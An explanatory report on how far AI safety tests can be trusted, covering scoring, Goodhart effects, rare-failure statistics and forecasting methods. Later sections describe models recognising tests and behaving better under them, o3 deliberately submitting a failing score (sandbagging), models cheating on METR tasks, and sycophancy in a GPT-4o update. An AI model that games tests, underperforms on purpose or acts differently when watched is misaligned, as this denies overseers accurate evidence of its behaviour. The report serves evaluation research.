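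With search off, the website was around two or three percentage points less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by as much as eight points, and on one benchmark it reversed which of the two did better. Asking the same question three times produced inconsistent answers for up to 21% of questions. The model also answered some questions in one setting that it refused in another.

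These gaps are much smaller than those in the Oxford trial, and few people would change their minds about a model because its accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. They matter more for claims about uncommon errors. If the medical chatbot's measured rate of dangerous answers is 2%, a two-point rise would double it. The study may also understate the difference for regular customers, because the researchers used ChatGPT without logging in, which excluded any effect of personalisation.

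A developer can close this gap more easily than the other gaps by testing the finished product, with its filters and search tool, as well as the bare model. Outsiders can run these tests too if the product is public, but before release they depend on the developer for access.

### Scoring rules and targets

Testers who agree on what a model did can still disagree about how to score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

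Counting cheated runs as successes gives a longer time horizon than counting them as failures. Someone who wants to rely on the model to work honestly should count them as failures. Someone worried about the model's full abilities might count them as successes, because the model could perhaps have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. The choice matters a lot here, because the highest time horizon is more than 20 times the lowest.

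A score also becomes less informative when developers try to improve it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a test a team runs often to track its progress becomes a target over time.

This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the medical chatbot's developer builds 20 versions, each of which gives dangerous answers 2% of the time, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. A typical version will make about 20 errors, but if the versions err independently, the best will make only about 12 by chance. The developer picks that version and reports an error rate of 1.2%, but patients still get dangerous answers 2% of the time. Training can widen the gap, because the team may adjust the model until it handles these questions, and others phrased like them, without making it any safer on the rest.

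A fresh set of questions would reveal the true rate. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want the tests that provide assurance kept separate from those that guide development. Developers should not be able to see the assurance tests or work out what is in them. But a secret test is harder for outsiders to criticise, and outside criticism exposed the salmon question. Letting independent experts inspect the questions in confidence would reduce this problem, though the public would then have to trust the experts.

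Making users' approval a target can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. This happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The chatbot validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

In an account published the following month, OpenAI said that its standard pre-release tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the model anyway. It had also started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

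The trial with users had good external validity because real customers were using the real product. But it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Testers correctly warned of the harm, though they had no score to support the warning. Their impressions were a better guide in this case than the measurements, but such impressions are hard to standardise, and a company with a launch date can easily overrule them.

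### Forecasts from real conversations

Since then, researchers at OpenAI have tried to use tests to make actual forecasts of how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model then grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

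The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will give them after release. Once it is released, the same grader checks its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates. Because the test prompts come from ordinary use, the model also has fewer clues that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They analysed the other three releases in hindsight.

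*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares simulated deployment with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, which gave only 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), little better than chance.

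The researchers also compared their method with the simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model. Weather forecasters make a similar comparison, since a forecast is of little use if it is no more accurate than assuming tomorrow will be like today. The table shows how often the simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate for GPT-5.4 than each alternative's.

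| Kinds of misbehaviour | Closer than Challenging Prompts | Closer than "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Over all 20 kinds, the simulation was not meaningfully better than assuming no change, but it was better in the cases where something did change. Those cases matter most for a decision about release, because someone who assumes no change will never predict that a new model will be worse than the last.

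Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Predicted and real rates were strongly correlated across 60 comparisons (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, so any method that gets their rough order right will produce a high correlation.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model superficially uses web search as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, this is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulated environment more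 easily than they can anticipate what users will ask.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that their method would have detected it before that model's release. This is weaker evidence than an actual warning before release, because they already knew what to look for.

Few outsiders can see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they may be able to use a version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat prompts as in real use. Forecasts based on WildChat were generally weaker than those based on OpenAI's own data, but still informative. An independent evaluator could therefore check a developer's forecast without relying on the developer for the prompts.

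This is good evidence that a developer can predict how often a model will do certain things in ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence of construct validity, because the predicted and observed rates come from the same grader. If the grader misses a subtle kind of flattery both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. Goodhart's law could also apply. If a developer trained its models to get good scores from the grader, both rates would fall even if users were no better off.

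The method also forecasts only the model's replies. It might predict that 20 in 100,000 replies will contain a dangerous medical error, but not how many patients will act on one. To find that out, a developer would still need studies of people, like the Oxford trial, or records of what happened to users afterwards.

The study also excludes conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex, so its main results are a poor guide to how agents behave when they work on their own. Even for ordinary chat, OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe harms, because a sample of everyday conversations may not include any.

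## How much a clean test result proves

Severe harms are often rare, so people who test for them often find nothing. If a tester gets the hypothetical medical chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, and gets the same advice again the next day, the chatbot can clearly fail in this way. If the tester instead tries 520 prompts and never gets such an answer, the chatbot may be incapable of giving one. Or it may recommend a lethal dose once in every 10,000 answers, which 520 prompts would be unlikely to reveal.

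Doctors also have to judge how much a clean result proves. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported a series of operations with no deaths or complications that these could still happen in the future. For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The number of patients, or of prompts in an AI test, is the easiest of these to turn into an upper limit on the risk.

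### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate. A system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and the formula is called the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for samples of more than 30.

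AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model handles all of them safely, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/520, or about 0.58%. At an assumed billion uses a day, the model could fail up to about 5.8 million times a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models already process billions of queries daily. To bring the limit down to 1,000 failures a day, testers would need to see the model handle about three million prompts without a failure.

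The 5.8 million is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, as this example does. It recommends using all the available information and the whole range of plausible rates. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gives an average of about 1.9 million failures a day, and another common starting point (the Jeffreys prior) gives about a million. Good evidence from similar models could make the estimate much lower. Drug-safety specialists have the same difficulty, because the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in trials look more common than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

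The example also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. It further assumes that the trials are independent and the scoring is correct, and these two assumptions often fail in ways that make the limit too low.

Trials are not independent if many of the prompts come from the same template, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey research. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much evidence as about 274 independent prompts, and the limit would rise to about 1.1%. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

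Sometimes readers can't tell what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users.

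If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 1.15%. The benchmark study that Caban cites also found scoring flaws in seven of the ten benchmarks, including AI graders that made arithmetic mistakes.

### The evidential ceiling

A regulator can't use the rule of three to determine how far a clean result should change her mind. Kaur addresses this with the "evidential ceiling", her term for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a limited testing budget.

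Suppose the regulator wants to know whether a model fails 0.1% of the time, which she considers too often, or 0.05% of the time, which she would accept. The chance of passing all 520 prompts is 59% for the worse model (0.999⁵²⁰) and 77% for the better one (0.9995⁵²⁰). Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. If she thought the two failure rates equally likely before the test, a clean result should lower her estimate of the chance that she has the worse model from 50% to about 44%.

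Kaur also works out how many clean prompts a regulator would need for a stronger result. Let p be the unacceptable failure rate, r the acceptable rate as a fraction of it (one half in this example), and τ the likelihood ratio that the regulator requires. Then:

n ≈ −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)]

The right τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, she should require a τ of 0.01. She then needs 915 clean prompts when p is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

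Kaur then assumes that no tester can run more than 100,000 prompts. With r still at one half, if failures are rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect score on all 100,000 prompts could not meet the modest standard of halving the odds of the worse hypothesis. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because the true rates are mostly unknown. But if one is, she thinks developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

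The table gives Kaur's figures for how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean result anyway.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

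The limit of 100,000 is debatable. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations, so a large developer could probably test for failures several times rarer than Kaur's boundary, but one-in-a-billion failures would still be far too rare to test for. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. She describes its mathematics as elementary, and the formulas are easy to check. Her conclusions about particular benchmarks are less certain because they depend on failure rates she had to assume.

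### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur argues that for common harms, a clean result is strong evidence. She wrote partly in reply to people who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If the regulator is choosing between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. A regulator who started at 50% should now put the probability of the higher rate at about 7%. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts, and seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined contain more prompts than that.

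Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes more testing. A developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight suites is that large.

Kaur also finds that when the rates in question are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is compatible with the idea that one failure proves more than any number of successes, because that idea concerns whether a model can fail, not how often it does. One reproduced lethal recommendation proves that the chatbot can give one, but it is a poor guide to the rate. A model with a 0.5% failure rate would average 2.6 failures in 520 prompts, and one with a 1% rate would average 5.2. A single failure is therefore evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than no failures.

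For rarer harms, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the higher of the two failure rates being compared is about 0.13%. When that rate is one in 100,000, a clean result provides almost no evidence, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds that the model has the higher rate.

Testers can also get more evidence from fewer trials if their test separates safe models from unsafe ones sharply. Suppose a team of pharmacists spends a day trying to get a lethal recommendation out of the chatbot, and would succeed with 90% of dangerous chatbots and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. If a different team independently fails too, the ratio falls to 1/81.

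These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team. The gap between the two rates matters more than the 90%. A team that could break 90% of dangerous chatbots and 85% of acceptable ones would learn little from failing, and five failed attempts by such teams would be weaker evidence than one by the pharmacists. Testers therefore need to know how often their method works on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and how often it gives a false alarm. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build reference models known to have the ability but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

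Developers could easily exaggerate this kind of evidence by counting every prompt as a trial. The pharmacists might send 100 messages in a day, but each builds on the last, so their day counts as one trial.

### The elicitation gap

Testers may miss a capability because they test for it badly. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and the most that anyone could get out of it. A model that solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises with a basic set-up might solve 60% with better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or further training. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

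The bound holds only if the successes were genuine, because a model that cheated or had memorised the answers can score above its real ability. It also applies to what the model can do when skilled people use it, not to what ordinary users like those in the Oxford trial can do with it.

The gap between a model's measured and actual ability matters most when a developer argues that its model is too weak to be dangerous. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, so it can't establish the upper limit this argument needs. The developer can make the argument more credible by trying hard to draw out the model's abilities and leaving a margin for error, but someone may still find a better method after release. The margin may have to be large, because AISI found that an agent's measured ability changes when the cap on its computing power is raised.

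Even very simple methods can change a test result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to get around their safety training. They first took one answer to each request, using the model's most probable word at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Like capability scores, these rates of harmful output depend on the testers' effort.

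The larger figures call for some caution because another language model graded the answers. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests sampled 10,000 times would show at least one "harmful" answer even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders make errors, and those errors matter more as the number of samples grows.

A test result also depends on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the requests in 25 ways that ordinary users might phrase them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. For the most effective rewording, the estimate was 19%. A developer that had tested only the original wording would have seen a clean result and learned very little about how the model handles the topic.

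Testers can search much harder than this, for example by using software to optimise prompts. But as Jones and colleagues point out, such a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. It can show that failures are possible, but not how many to expect after release.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast rare failures from a test that may not contain any. They estimate how often each prompt would produce a bad answer if it were sent many times, and call this the prompt's elicitation probability. This is more informative than recording whether each prompt produced a bad answer in the test, because two prompts can both look clean even though one would produce a bad answer once in a million tries and the other once in a hundred.

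Much of the risk after release comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of users will send worse prompts. The method estimates how much worse, in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a small test set, usually of 100 to 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against ln S, where S is the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reasons to expect these points to lie close to a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
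4. Fit the line and extend it to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release. The forecast for the worst prompt is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the points lie on a straight line, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in scale, to about −2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and −1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst should produce a bad answer about 1.7% of the time. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures.

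To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, the share was 86%.

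The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false assurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than the highest ten.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues took a shortcut by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The average error there was only about 1.5-fold, which suggests that the method also works without the shortcut.

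They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all the prompts. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many users.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data, that the ten highest scores are typical of the extremes, and that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts. Because of the last assumption, it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking it would require far more prompts than they had the resources to generate.

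### Later tests of the forecasts

The most direct later test gave worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real WildChat messages labeled "toxic". They used eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and measured risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast risk for the worst message was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 messages to 2,050 and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

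Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can fail. The points may not follow a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that turns up after release. In an artificial game where a model has to keep a password secret, they made 0.32% of the prompts a particularly effective kind of attack. A test set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one of these attacks, but a set of 44 usually contained none, in which case the line described only the ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts carry little information about the attacks, a better way of drawing the line won't help.

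Jones and colleagues may have got better results because their requests for each substance came from one model following one instruction, and so were probably more alike than messages from real users. The WildChat result shows that the method can fail on natural prompts even over a short extrapolation. It doesn't show that forecasts of serious misuse would be equally poor, since an offensive first word is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon.

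Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it about threefold on WildChat. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

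Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They took 7,725 reworded harmful requests, used 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and found that the prediction was close. But the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so this is weak evidence about how well the method works when extrapolating to a group a thousand times larger.

Their main contribution is a more efficient way to estimate the elicitation probabilities that the forecast needs. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample answers from it, and give less weight to each answer the more the unsafe version favoured it compared with the original. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model directly, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes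 another method, whose estimates could also be used in the forecasts. More precise estimates would reduce the noise in the ten highest scores, but they can't make up for kinds of prompt that the test set lacks.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the prompts that people send. A developer could then refit the line as new kinds of prompt appeared and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. The forecasts would depend less on the original test set, but the model would already be in public use.

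## When a system can tell that it is being tested

The rule of three and the forecasts of rare failures both assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. The assumption fails if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness, a term that implies nothing about consciousness. A model can learn to recognize tests because exam questions and scenarios about invented companies look different from what customers type.

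### What awareness does to a clean result

Suppose an unsafe version of the hypothetical medical chatbot goes along with a patient's dangerous self-diagnosis in 5% of conversations, and a safe version never does. A regulator thinks she is equally likely to have either. Testers run 100 conversations, and the chatbot does not do this in any of them.

The safe version would always produce this record. If the unsafe version can't recognise a test, it would produce it 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). The likelihood ratio is about 0.006, and she should put the chance that she has the unsafe version at 0.6%.

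If the unsafe version recognises all the tests and behaves well in all of them, both versions always pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so she should still think there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is unsafe. Another 10,000 conversations of the same kind would not change her estimate.

Partial recognition can work in two ways, with very different results:

| What the unsafe version recognises | Chance it passes 100 conversations | Chance it passes 1,000 |
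|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Each conversation separately, 90% of the time | 61% | 0.7% |
| The whole test at once, with a 90% chance | 90% | 90% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, testers can make up for the system's awareness by running ten times as many conversations. In the third row, a feature shared by the whole test, such as the layout of the questions, reveals to the system that it is being tested, and the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.9. Testers would then learn more from one test of a different kind than from any number of extra prompts.

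*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside organisation that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had so often remarked on being tested that the organisation considered its own results unreliable.

### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell that it is being tested is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the user wanted to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from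 each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability also grows with a model's size.

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell when prompted, but not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted. The question may itself prompt suspicion, and nobody has checked that models answer it honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's private traffic. Li and colleagues also found that every model they compared rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, so models that seem to recognise a test may partly be reacting to another model's writing style.

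Researchers can instead count remarks in a model's written reasoning, such as "this appears to be a test". Models make these remarks unprompted, but a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that outsiders see only part of most models' reasoning. The count also depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks less than 5% of the time in every condition.

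The remaining method is to read a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues compared the activity of six open-weight models on 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity as a detector, called a probe. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies did not mention a test, and the probe barely predicted which prompts would lead to a mention. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation with these mentions was lower than that of a randomly chosen direction in the model's activity.

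A probe may also detect a prompt's format rather than the model's awareness of being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues took their real prompts from chatbot conversations and their test prompts from benchmarks, so format could explain part of their result.

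### Rates in recent models

The best-known figures come from the training of OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI studied in 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to a March 2026 OpenAI post, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of capabilities training. That stretch came before any safety training and did not include the alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. The 20.6% therefore does not describe the released o3 or tests in general.

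For later models, Forkast reports Apollo Research's counts for GPT-5.6 Sol, and O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, gives AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Models compared | What the testers measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in capabilities training | Remarks about an alignment test, per sample | 2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint and GPT-5.6 Sol | Remarks about an alignment test, per sample | 43% | 16% |
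| Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor | Tests the model correctly identified | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor | Interactions in which the model disclosed that it recognised a test | 11% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.6 recognised more tests than its predecessor but much less often said that it was being tested. A drop in such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model has become less aware of tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI cautions in its system card against reading the drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's remarks as good news.

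Anthropic looked for both kinds of sign in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the system card (not O'Brien's report of the same title), 6.5% of the model's turns showed internal signs of awareness without a remark, 0.8% contained a remark without internal signs, and 0.3% had both. Another 9.4% were unclear. The internal method found far more turns than counting remarks did, but it missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test. The rate also depends on the unit counted, since internal signs appeared in about 29% of transcripts.

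Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's rate of remarks about being tested as "significantly higher than in prior models". The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, describes that model's awareness of being tested as "significant, and not always verbalized".

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave no differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work which found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently.

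The most direct evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from editing a model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

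An effect of this size makes a clean result weaker evidence, but still useful. If awareness halved the unsafe chatbot's misbehaviour in tests, from 5% to 2.5%, the chatbot would still pass 100 conversations only 8% of the time, and a clean result would still lower the regulator's estimate from 50% to about 7%. The full effect could be larger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research suggested in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that, after the visible passages are removed, a system may still recognise to some extent that it is being tested without writing it down.

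Anthropic tried a different intervention on Opus 4.6, suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. The company, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out whether this is so.

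Other studies found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which remarks about being tested had limited influence on behaviour. By contrast, Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the research company Goodfire which found that such remarks inflate the measured safety of newer open-weight models. Good evidence shows that awareness changes how some models behave in some tests, but nobody has a correction that works for all of them.

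Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. A bad result in an implausible test may therefore exaggerate the danger.

### Underperforming on purpose

The evidence that models deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, is narrower. OpenAI and Apollo Research built a test that gave models a possible incentive to score low, such as a high score blocking their release. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of its capabilities training. In one case O'Brien describes, it worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test and then submitted a failing score.

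This shows that a model can underperform on purpose without being instructed to. It is weak evidence about ordinary tests of dangerous capabilities, where the model isn't told that it will be penalized for doing well. If sandbagging did occur in those tests, it would widen the elicitation gap.

### The comparison with defeat devices

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and adjusted the engine to pass it. On the road, the cars polluted far more. Regulators call such a component a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that some AI models contain something with the same structure, and defines it by three conditions:

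- Some feature of the input distinguishes tests from real use.
- The model's behaviour depends on that feature, and neither the model nor its operator declares this.
- The model does better on the test's stated criterion in tests than it does in use.

The definition excludes a filter that openly refuses suspicious requests, because its operator declares what it does. It also excludes a model that merely handles unfamiliar questions badly. Measurements like those of Li and colleagues address only the first condition. To test the other two, researchers need experiments like the one on o3, and such experiments have given mixed results.

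The two cases differ in how the behaviour arose. Engineers designed Volkswagen's software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and the people who approved it. Ferrara argues that the same pattern can emerge in AI models through training, without anyone intending it. He thinks training that rewards good behaviour under evaluation may favour it, much as predation favours camouflage in prey. He presents this as a working hypothesis, reports no new experiments, and acknowledges that the main demonstrations are sensitive to how researchers word their prompts. He also leaves open who should be liable when nobody designed the behaviour.

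He deliberately left intent out of his definition, which makes it useful for detection but poorly suited to assigning blame. It covers both a company that submits a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard and a model whose training data happened to include the test questions.

The comparison is more useful for showing how to detect the problem. Independent researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between the cars' test and road emissions by measuring them on the road. Ferrara proposes something similar for AI, in which testers vary one kind of cue at a time, such as the apparent identity of the user, and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Nobody has yet validated the method, and it would miss any cue that testers did not think to vary.

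### What testers can do about it

Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. Hobbhahn said that this had made good tests much slower to build, partly because models are wrong about some facts. One OpenAI model treated the existence of a successor called o4 as impossible, so his team had to rewrite the scenario to fit that mistake. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was, so adding realistic detail may not be the best way to disguise a test.

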